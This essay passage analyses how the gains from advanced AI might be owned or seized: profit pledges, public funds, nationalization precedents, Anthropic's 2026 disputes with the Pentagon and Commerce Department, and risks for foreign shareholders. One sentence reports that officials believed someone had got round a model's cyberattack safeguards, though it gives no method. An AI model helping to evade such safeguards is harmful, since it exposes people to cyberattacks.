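Signing early benefits both sides. Nobody yet knows which developer will win, so the expected cost to each is small. The promise might also help a developer attract staff or gain public trust now. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law would probably allow such a promise, because courts give directors wide freedom over donations.

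The clause is less certain to bind a company decades later. A public pledge alone gives nobody a clear right to sue. A contract would be stronger if an independent beneficiary could enforce it and had to consent to any change. Even then, the company might move its profits into an affiliate that never signed, or become too powerful for a court to control. OpenAI wrote a profit cap into its agreements with investors, but the cap lasted only until the company reorganized in 2025. A foundation that already owned shares would be in a better position than one waiting for a donation, though its shares could be diluted.

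### A public fund or shares for each citizen

Supporters of public stakes argue that the public helped make AI. The findings in the Sanders bill describe models as a product of humanity's books, code, art and conversations, which companies used without paying. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, which is different from taking half of a private company. Training on people's work may create a debt to them, but that would not obviously justify taking half of a chipmaker or a robot manufacturer.

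The more practical argument is that if AI lowers wages, governments will lose much of their tax revenue and need another source, and voters who own no shares will need some other claim on output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for long-term income support with taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes, neither of which would require the government to own shares.

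*Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay by Trammell and Ho (2026) for Epoch AI, compares these plans by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives them cash but very little control. With a public fund, the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal capital grants give each citizen shares of their own, so the dividends and votes do not pass through the state. Under the plan that gives citizens the most control, they would also have "kill switches" that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can stop production by going on strike.

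Control matters in their comparison because people who no longer work may have less power to keep their benefits. But Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support large numbers of retired and disabled people whose labor earns little, and that this support need not end.

A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,400 per American. If the government handed out the shares directly, citizens who kept them could benefit from AI companies' growth without waiting for Congress to approve a payment. But others might sell them in the first week and have nothing later, so some plans would restrict sales. A fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot easily judge, and it can vote as one large shareholder. Millions of small shareholders would have trouble doing either.

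The same figure roughly shows who would gain from the Sanders bill. An American with $40,800 in AI shares would lose $20,400 of them and gain an interest in the fund worth the same amount. People with less would gain overall, including many who own AI companies only through a modest holding in an index fund. This estimate values the fund at its full market price, which is generous because Congress would control the payouts.

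### A regulator that owns the company

Critics of the bill quoted by The Center Square expect it to drive AI companies abroad. Another common objection is that the government would become a poor regulator. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but a later Congress could bail them out with other money.

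DeHaven points out that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If the government also owned 5% of the shares, its total interest would be about 25 cents, and at 50% it would be about 60 cents. At 50% ownership, a safety rule that cost AI companies $100 billion a year would cost the government about $60 billion, most of it money that citizens had come to expect. OpenAI's offer would add much less to the government's incentive to avoid such a rule, although a company that volunteers shares while regulators are examining its models may still hope for more lenient treatment.

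There is some evidence that governments go easier on businesses they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Most of the public owners were local governments, and none had a commission with a legal duty to promote public safety. Sanders wants the voting shares so that the public can stop dangerous developments from inside the company. But his commission would also be responsible for the fund's solvency, and slowing down a profitable AI system would reduce everyone's check.

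## A government that takes over the company

A government might decide that an AI company is too dangerous or too important to leave in private hands. It could then buy the company, control it through orders, or put it under emergency management.

A purchase replaces the shareholders' claim with a payment, so they gain nothing if the company grows afterward. Orders, licenses and compulsory contracts don't change who owns the shares, but they control what the company may sell and to whom. Shareholders keep any resulting profits and bear any losses, usually without compensation. In an emergency conservatorship, the shares still exist, but an official takes over the powers of the board and the shareholders and largely decides whether the shares ever pay anything.

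### British coal, priced by a tribunal

On January 1, 1947, Britain's Labour government took over 958 collieries from about 800 companies. An independent tribunal had estimated what a willing buyer would have paid for them without nationalization. It multiplied the yearly profit the industry could maintain by a number of years and arrived at £164.66 million. Owners received about another £78 million for coke ovens, brickworks, houses and farmland.

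The British government paid coal owners mostly in its own bonds, which replaced their claim on profits with fixed payments. Someone who held British government bonds from 1947 to 1977 got back the same number of pounds after prices had risen about sixfold. Many coal owners were probably still better off than if they had kept their mines, because demand for coal began to fall in the late 1950s. Owners of a growing industry would have given up much more.

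The valuation date matters most when a company is growing. Britain nationalized its shipbuilders and aircraft makers in 1977 but based compensation on what their shares would have been worth in the six months to February 1974. Several owners sued, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Britain in 1986. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026, so compensation in November based on the May valuation would have given its owners roughly a third less than the company was then valued at.

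### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In September 2008, as their losses grew, a federal regulator put both into conservatorship. The Treasury promised them money, and in return it received a 10% yearly dividend on its support, payable before other shareholders received anything, and the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock for almost nothing. The government paid the existing shareholders nothing, and Fannie Mae's closing share price fell from $7.04 on the last trading day before the takeover to 73 cents on the next.

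By 2012 the companies had drawn about $187 billion, so they owed the Treasury a 10% dividend of about $19 billion a year. That August, as they returned to profit, the Treasury and the regulator replaced this dividend with one that took nearly all of the companies' profits. The companies paid $130 billion in 2013. By the end of 2019 they had paid about $300 billion, none of which reduced what they owed for the original support.

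Shareholders mostly lost in court. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers, because Congress let it serve the public's interests as well as the companies'. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected claims of an unconstitutional taking, reasoning that shareholders in such heavily regulated companies had no right to keep the government out. In 2023 a jury awarded some shareholders $612 million for a breach of fair dealing, about 0.2% of what the Treasury had received.

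Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI developers. But a developer that could not pay for the computing power it had agreed to buy might ask a government for a rescue, and the government could demand similar terms.

### Aramco and Venezuela

Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from four American oil companies in stages. It took 25% in 1973 for about $500 million, raised its stake to 60% in 1974, and finished paying for the rest in 1980. The price was based on book value, which was roughly what the wells, pipelines and equipment had cost, less depreciation. It did not include the value of the roughly 150 billion barrels of oil in the ground.

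The companies accepted this partly because they kept other benefits. Daniel Yergin recounts in *The Prize* (1991) that they received 21 cents a barrel for their services and could market 80% of the oil. At 1976 production, the fee came to roughly $650 million a year. The companies had bargaining power because Saudi Arabia needed their engineers and customers.

Venezuela's takeover of several heavy-oil projects in 2007 was much less friendly. ConocoPhillips rejected the government's terms and left. An international tribunal awarded it $8.7 billion in 2019, but Venezuela had not paid by the end of 2025. Delay alone can ruin compensation in a fast-growing economy, because an unpaid award is a fixed claim that doesn't grow with output.

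An AI developer also has experts whom a government would need, and unlike oil fields, they can resign. A government might therefore pay the staff generously to stay and offer the shareholders very little.

### What American law requires

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that this property can be corporate stock as well as land. Courts usually award fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a government that expected an AI model to win a war would not have to pay for the value of winning.

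Courts also try to exclude from compensation any price changes that the government's own project causes. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay for the part of a tugboat's value that its own wartime demand had created. The same principle should prevent the government from announcing a takeover, waiting for the price to fall, and then paying the lower amount.

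The president usually needs permission from Congress to take over a company. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back. The ruling protects shareholders from a seizure the president orders alone, but not from one that Congress authorizes.

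The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate scarce materials and facilities and finance new production. Its original power to requisition property expired in 1953, so it doesn't authorize the government to take a company's shares. A supplier can normally refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular prices and terms. It's unsettled whether the act could force a developer to supply a model on terms it has never offered.

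A government order can cost owners as much as a seizure without entitling them to compensation. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that their workers would move to mining metals that were more useful. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, partly because it had not taken possession of the mines. But when the government seized coal mines during a labor dispute in 1943, it became responsible for losses it caused while in charge, and one owner, Pewee Coal, won $2,241.26.

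### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require that AI suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic removed most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

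Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The courts have split over the designations. On August 27 the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge set aside one designation and rejected the wider ban on doing business with contractors. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November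 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

The majority read the law to cover any supplier that might alter a product to refuse a task, even with good intentions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the court answered that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude. The dissenting judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between the Pentagon's terms and the label. Shareholders in other developers therefore also have a stake in the case.

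Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A $3 billion loss would be under 5% of its yearly sales at the third-quarter rate. Its revenue kept growing, and investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion while one label remained in force. In an April order quoted by MeriTalk, the appeals court described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That was reasonable for the loss of one customer, but the government soon interfered with Anthropic's sales to everyone else.

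### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

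Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

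The order may have exceeded the government's authority. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law most clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to its servers, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says the law is unsettled on whether the answers count as exports. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote use, which suggests that existing law might not cover it.

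According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30 and no longer requires a license. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

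A company that lost all its sales for 18 days would lose about 5% of its yearly revenue, while its computing bills continued. Anthropic lost less because its older models stayed available. Its shareholders received no compensation, and they would have had trouble proving that such a brief restriction was a taking. A permanent ban on its best models could destroy most of the company's value, and shareholders could still have trouble proving a taking.

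In 2026 the government found it much easier to stop Anthropic from selling a product than to make it sell one. The government shut down two models worldwide with one letter, but the Pentagon's threats did not persuade the company to drop its two restrictions. A government that wanted to direct the company's research would probably need control of its board.

### Buying control without buying the company

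That control might be cheap. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could buy the whole company for $200 million or a controlling 51% for $102 million. At Anthropic, it could instead take only the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T stock, which together elect the entire board but have no claim on profits.

Porcaro expects a court would award some compensation for control of Anthropic, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, which could lower the award further because the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

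The public's Class A shares would still exist, so their holders might struggle to show that the government had taken anything from them. Anthropic had also warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. Like Fannie Mae's shareholders, they would own a claim on profits that a government-appointed board could decide never to pay out. A court might well reject this maneuver, and Porcaro notes that engineers might leave. But Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's filing, so a buyer could not easily claim to be surprised.

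### What a forbidden technology is worth

Suppose Congress bans private companies from running the most capable models and then buys the leading developer. A willing buyer would pay only for the business that remains legal, so the government could offer that amount and call it fair market value. The shareholders would argue that the ban and the purchase were parts of one project, and that a court should ignore the fall in price that the ban caused. Their argument would be weaker if the ban had come years earlier and applied to everyone. No precedent clearly settles how the court would value an AI company in this position.

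The developer in the earlier example has a 90% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion. If the government is certain to buy it in the $20 trillion outcome, the developer's value beforehand depends heavily on the price the government will pay.

| Price the government pays in the $20 trillion outcome | Average value to shareholders beforehand |
|---|---|
| $20 trillion, the full value | $2.45 trillion |
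| $2.45 trillion, the market price if nobody expected a takeover | $0.70 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion, the market price if everyone expected a takeover | $0.50 trillion |
| Nothing | $0.45 trillion |

The $0.5 trillion price comes from a circular calculation. If the government will pay the earlier market price P, and investors know this, then:

P = 0.9 × $0.5 trillion + 0.1 × P

Solving for P gives $0.5 trillion. The government could then buy a company worth $20 trillion at the market price, a fortieth of its value. In principle a court should correct for this, but it would have to estimate what the price would have been if investors had never feared a takeover.

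Full compensation might not preserve the shareholders' share of output either. A government that owed $20 trillion would probably pay in bonds, and bonds that locked in today's interest rates would fall far behind a fast-growing economy.

### Will governments nationalize AI?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would run some kind of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that such AI would decide military power and that startups could not protect it from foreign spies. The government might work with the companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, instead of confiscating them. Lockheed typically keeps about a tenth of its sales as operating profit, so shareholders in a similar AI contractor might earn a steady income without receiving much of the gain from transformative AI.

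Others argue that governments should take over, which is weaker evidence that they will. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) points to support on the right as well, among Trump supporters who now welcome government stakes in private companies.

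Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a full takeover is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The industry is too large and has too many participants to resemble the Manhattan Project. They expect the government to add controls gradually as its security concerns grow. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control altogether, noting that every major technological revolution eventually prompts calls for it.

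Events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's prediction best. The government used a procurement label and an export letter, and it took small stakes in other companies. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a White House framework for undeployed models. Buying Anthropic at its listing price would cost about 5% of a year's American output, while a letter costs almost nothing, so officials have little reason to buy the company as long as letters work.

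A war or an AI disaster could quickly lead a government to take over an AI developer. The United States took control of its railroads in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920. It paid their owners a yearly rent based on average income over the three years to June 1917. That was reasonable for railroads, but an AI developer's average income over the previous three years might be a tiny fraction of its current revenue, or even a loss.

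Suppliers and customers would not always lose when the developer's shareholders did.

| Form of control | Developer's shareholders | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Receive a payment and lose future growth | Gain a solvent buyer with great bargaining power | Depend on the government for access |
| Orders and licenses | Keep whatever profit the rules allow | Lose sales if the rules slow AI, or gain defense orders | May lose the best models without warning |
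| Conservatorship | May receive nothing for years | May have contracts canceled | Probably keep most services |

Nvidia could sell more chips to a government racing a foreign rival than to a private developer worried about its debts. But several developers now compete for Nvidia's chips, whereas a single national project could press for lower prices and use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. Companies that use AI might pay less if the government sold access at cost, or they might lose access to the best models if it reserved them for itself.

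## Holding the assets from another country

Foreign shareholders depend on two governments, their own and the company's, and on more intermediaries than local shareholders do. For example, a saver in India who owns $10,000 of Nvidia shares through a local broker depends on both the Indian and US governments. India makes few of the chips and models that would drive a transformed economy, so shares like these are one of the main ways for people there to own part of that economy.

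### Between the saver and Nvidia

Nvidia's shareholder register doesn't include the saver's name. The registered owner of most listed American shares is Cede & Co., which acts for the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository in New York. DTC records how many Nvidia shares each American broker or custodian bank holds. One of those firms holds the Indian broker's shares, sometimes without knowing who the final owners are. Under American law, investors normally have a claim against their own broker and can't demand the shares from Nvidia or DTC.

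| Link | What the saver needs from it | If it fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Indian broker | Accurate records of who owns what | The saver must prove ownership, and shares may be missing |
| American broker or custodian | Separation of clients' shares from its own | Shares usually move to another firm, sometimes after a long wait |
| DTC | The central record of holdings | Trading stops, and owners may be unable to move their shares |
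| Nvidia | Profits and dividends | In a bankruptcy, the shares are probably worthless |
| American government | A stable tax rate and no freeze | The saver receives less, or nothing for years |
| Indian government | Permission to move money out and back | The saver can't buy more, or can't freely use the proceeds |
| The dollar | Its value in rupees | The shares buy less at home |

When a broker fails, its clients usually suffer more from delay than from lost money. In 2019 Indian regulators found that the broker Karvy had pledged about $320 million of its clients' shares as collateral for its own loans. India's depository keeps an account for each client, and within weeks it had returned shares to about 83,000 clients. The depository has no such accounts for American shares. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a trustee quickly moved about 110,000 customer accounts, worth $92 billion, from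 its American broker to other firms, but some clients of its London affiliate waited years to get their assets back.

### When sanctions break the chain

Millions of Russians once owned shares in companies such as Apple and Tesla through local brokers. Russia's central depository held many of these shares through Euroclear, a depository in Brussels. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Euroclear stopped processing the Russian depository's transactions, and the EU put the depository under sanctions. In late 2023 Russia's finance minister said that more than 3.5 million people had frozen foreign assets, worth about $16 billion. Most of these people were not under sanctions themselves, and companies such as Apple had not refused to pay them.

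Russian investors have since recovered most of their frozen assets, according to the head of Russia's central bank, quoted in Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). One method was substitute bonds, which Russian companies issued at home to replace foreign bonds whose payments had stopped. That method would not help someone who owns shares in an American AI company, since the company would have no reason to issue replacement shares in the owner's country.

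Western governments froze about €260 billion of the Russian central bank's own reserves in 2022, and the reserves are still frozen. About €210 billion is in the EU, including €185 billion at Euroclear, according to The Straits Times' *Four EU countries seek to reopen debate on Russian frozen assets* (2026). Sanctions need unanimous renewal every six months, so any one member state could once have ended the freeze by blocking renewal. In December 2025 the EU banned transfers of the reserves under a separate regulation, adopted by majority vote (Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026)). The reserves will now stay frozen even if the sanctions lapse, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

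The EU has not confiscated Russia's frozen reserves. The European Commission proposed using them to fund a loan to Ukraine of up to €165 billion, but Belgium feared it would face Russia's lawsuits alone, and the EU borrowed €90 billion to lend to Ukraine instead. In November 2026 the Commission proposed another €45 billion of joint borrowing (Euronews' *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt* (2026)). The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the reserves into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra's *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (2026)).

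Even without confiscation, a freeze can destroy most of a holding's share of output. When frozen Russian bonds at Euroclear mature, they turn into cash, on which the owners earn nothing. Euroclear earned €2.3 billion on sanctioned Russian assets in the first half of 2026 and set aside €1.5 billion of that for the EU, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). If output grew by 20% a year, cash that earned nothing for ten years would keep 16% of its original share of output, even if the owner then got it all back. Frozen stock does better if the freeze ends, because the owner still has the same claim on the company, however large it has become.

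A dispute over one client's assets can also endanger a depository's other clients. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the Russian central bank in a suit for about €200 billion against Euroclear, which has about €9 billion of capital. Euroclear doesn't recognize the court, and the rating agency Fitch considers the risk remote over the next 12 to 18 months, but Russia could try to enforce the judgment in other countries. In July the EU changed its rules so that European courts can forbid such attempts, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). The Russian central bank has responded by asking a Brussels court to seize Euroclear's correspondence with EU institutions.

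### Trapped in Russia and Cyprus

Foreigners who owned Russian shares had the opposite problem. Russia barred investors from "unfriendly" countries from selling and paid their dividends into restricted accounts. Index providers valued the shares at practically zero, and BlackRock's clients alone lost about $17 billion. Yet Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, made a record profit in 2023 and paid its Russian shareholders a record dividend. The value of a Sberbank share therefore depended on its owner's nationality. EU investors still could not leave the Russian market in late 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025), and a decree that September sped up the sale of assets Russia had seized.

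Savers' own governments can also restrict how they use their money. In March 2013 Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks while it negotiated a rescue. Depositors at the Bank of Cyprus eventually lost 47.5% of their deposits above €100,000 and received shares in the bank instead. At Laiki, the second-largest bank, uninsured depositors lost nearly everything. The government also limited withdrawals to €300 a day and restricted transfers abroad, and it lifted the last controls in April 2015. A Cypriot who owned American shares would have kept them, but could not have freely used the money from selling them after bringing it home.

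India already limits how much savers can send abroad. In 2025 the limit was $250,000 a year per person. Few Indians could reach that, but the country's mutual funds share a limit of about $7 billion. When the funds approached their limit in early 2022, regulators told them to stop taking new money for foreign shares.

### Russia in 1917, China in 1949

Investment Officer, summarizing the returns yearbook by Dimson and colleagues, lists total losses for investors in Russian shares in 1917 and 2022 and in Chinese shares in 1949. Owners of German bonds lost everything in the hyperinflation of 1922–23.

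Foreign owners eventually recovered a little. In 1914 French investors held Russian securities worth roughly $2.3 billion. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay $400 million, about 1% of the original value after adjusting for inflation. In 1979 China agreed to pay $80.5 million for $197 million of seized American property, or 41%. But American output in dollars had grown almost tenfold in the 30 years since the seizures, so as a share of that output, the owners recovered only about 4% of what they had lost.

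Leaving failed markets out of the historical record makes shares look safer than they were. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann's *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999) covers 39 markets, including many that closed for years. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, before dividends, the American rate produces a 23-fold gain, while the median rate produces less than a doubling. In *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2022), Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty used records from 39 developed countries since 1841. They estimated a 12% chance that a diversified investor in one of those countries would lose purchasing power over 30 years. Using American data alone, they put the chance at about 1%.

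The omission matters much less for someone who owned the whole world's shares. Russia made up about 6% of the world market in 1900. A Russian who owned only Russian shares lost everything, but losing 6% of a holding once lowers its average return over 126 years by only 0.05 percentage points a year.

### What a falling dollar does to bonds and shares

Suppose the dollar falls by 20% against the rupee and every other currency. A bond that pays $1,000 still pays $1,000, so the Indian saver receives 20% fewer rupees.

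A share can lose less because the company may also earn in other currencies. Suppose a company earns 40% of its profit in the United States and 60% elsewhere, and the dollar falls 20% against the rupee and the company's other currencies. Its foreign profit is then worth 25% more in dollars (1/0.8), so its total profit rises 15% in dollars and falls only 8% in rupees (1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92). The currency in which the stock exchange quotes the share doesn't affect this result.

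AI companies may take longer to adjust. Nvidia mostly charges foreign customers in dollars, so a weaker dollar makes its chips cheaper for them and increases its profit only if they buy more or it raises its prices. In the short run, shares may therefore be nearly as exposed as bonds. Currency risk has added about 6 percentage points to the total risk of both foreign shares and foreign bonds, according to Family Wealth Report's account of the yearbook. That is a larger proportional increase for bonds, because their prices usually fluctuate less.

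To remove the currency risk, the saver could agree in advance to sell dollars for rupees at a fixed rate. This hedge costs roughly the difference between the two countries' interest rates. If an AI boom raised American rates to 21% while Indian rates stayed at 7%, a hedged American bond would earn about 7%, so the saver would gain nothing from the boom.

### What foreigners may own

An Indian saver can buy Nvidia shares freely, since American law mainly restricts foreigners who want influence over a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. If the business has sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, the committee can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat or access to secrets. Purely passive stakes of up to 10% are generally exempt from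 review. In February 2025 President Trump directed officials to tighten limits on Chinese investment in AI and other strategic industries, but said that passive investment from every country was still welcome.

Foreign owners of land face stricter rules. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell land in Wyoming where it mined cryptocurrency, because the site was within a mile of a nuclear missile base. More than half of American states limit foreign ownership of farmland. In 2025 Texas barred many buyers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from acquiring most kinds of real estate. The Philippine constitution forbids nearly all foreign ownership of land.

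China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so foreigners who buy shares in Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, own part of a Cayman Islands company instead. That company has contracts that entitle it to profits from the Chinese companies holding the necessary licenses. If Chinese courts refused to enforce those contracts, the foreign shareholders would have little left to claim.

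### Taxes on owners who cannot vote

The United States withholds 25% of dividends paid to Indian residents, and 30% where no tax treaty applies. It generally does not tax foreigners' gains from selling shares. Nvidia returns most of its cash through buybacks, so its foreign shareholders currently pay little US tax.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill whose Section 899 would have raised taxes on investors from countries that the House considered unfair in taxing American companies. The rate on dividends would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, to as much as 50%. Congress dropped the section weeks later, after other large economies agreed to spare American companies from parts of a global minimum tax. Suppose a company pays out 5% of its value in dividends every year, and a foreign saver reinvests what remains after tax. After ten years at a 25% tax rate, the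 saver would own about 88% as many shares as an untaxed owner. At a 50% rate, the saver would own about 78% as many.

Bonds could be a target too. In November 2024, the economist Stephen Miran suggested that the US government could keep part of the interest it owes foreign governments on Treasury bonds. Trump chose Miran as his chief economic adviser soon afterward.

A much larger tax already applies when foreign shareholders die. The American estate tax exempts only $60,000 of a nonresident's American assets, and India has no treaty that raises the limit. Someone in India who died owning $1 million of American shares would leave their heirs a bill of about $333,000.

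Voters may find it easier to tax foreigners than themselves. The Sanders bill would dilute foreigners' shares too, but only Americans would receive money from the fund.

### If poorer countries stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have plenty of workers, who become much more productive when their country imports modern equipment and know-how. Once machines can replace workers, having many workers is no longer an advantage. Trammell and Patel argue that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person would then stay proportional to the capital per person it started with.

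Natural resources could help some countries, and oil is already attracting data centers to the Gulf. But resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a less permanent version of this conclusion. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, poorer countries automate along the same path as rich ones, but later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000, it loses $48,000. The delay is:

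delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years (3 × log₂10). In the essay's central scenario, growth in the leading economies approaches 18% a year over 15 years. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The gap might close afterward, though in some futures the essay considers, it never does. The result depends on robots being able to do most physical work. If they couldn't, poorer countries could specialize in that work.

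Under either account, people in a country that had fallen behind could still receive part of the gains if they owned shares in the companies that were ahead. Few of them own much now. *Capitalization of the World* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) uses household surveys from 51 countries with a combined population of about 4.6 billion. In 2020, 27% of those people had more than $100 a year of income from interest, dividends, rent and private pensions, up from 12% in 2000, largely because of China.

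Foreign shares are rarer still. Indian residents held only about $10 of foreign shares and bonds per person in 2025, whereas Norway's government fund owned more than $350,000 of foreign assets per Norwegian. India's central bank also held about $700 billion of reserves, or nearly $500 per Indian. But reserves are mostly bonds, deposits and gold, which would probably fall behind a fast-growing economy, and foreign governments can freeze much of them, as they did with Russia's.

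### When most of the AI is in one country

A world index fund protects its owner fairly well if one ordinary country stops paying foreigners, but less well if the United States does. Dimson and colleagues find that American companies make up 62% of the world's stock market value. A speaker in MSCI's *Investment Trends in Focus* puts the share at about 70%, and says the United States also accounts for at least 60% of the private capital held by large investors. A successful AI boom in the United States would push these figures higher.

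Suppose world output grows tenfold, American shares also rise tenfold, and shares elsewhere only double. The table shows three foreign investors and how much of their original share of output they would keep if every country paid them, and if one country then refused to pay. The smaller country starts as 5% of the world fund and 10% of the portfolio split evenly among ten countries.

| Starting portfolio | Every country pays | A smaller country refuses | The United States refuses |
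|---|---|---|---|
| American shares only | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| World fund, 62% American | 70% | 69% | 8% |
| Ten countries, 10% each | 28% | 26% | 18% |

The even split does better than the world fund on average only if the United States is more than 80% likely to refuse, but it protects against the worst outcome. If the United States refused, the world fund's owner would have about a quarter less purchasing power than at the start, while the even split's owner would have 80% more than at the start.

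Using several brokers would not help much, because most listed American shares are held at the Depository Trust Company (DTC) whichever country the investor's broker is in. Shares in ASML or TSMC would depend less on the American government, though TSMC adds the risk of a war over Taiwan.

The United States looks unlikely now to refuse to honor foreigners' claims in general. Foreigners owned about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, and a seizure would scare off investors whose money AI companies need. But the United States has taken enemy property in wartime. In 1918 it auctioned the American business of the German company Bayer, including the aspirin trademark, for $5.3 million.

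Foreign owners have some protection if they can move new investment elsewhere. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. With returns that high, a government that wanted to keep its AI industry would have a strong reason to treat investors well. For investments that are hard to sell, Trammell and Patel favor capital that can move if a tax or other shock hits its host country.

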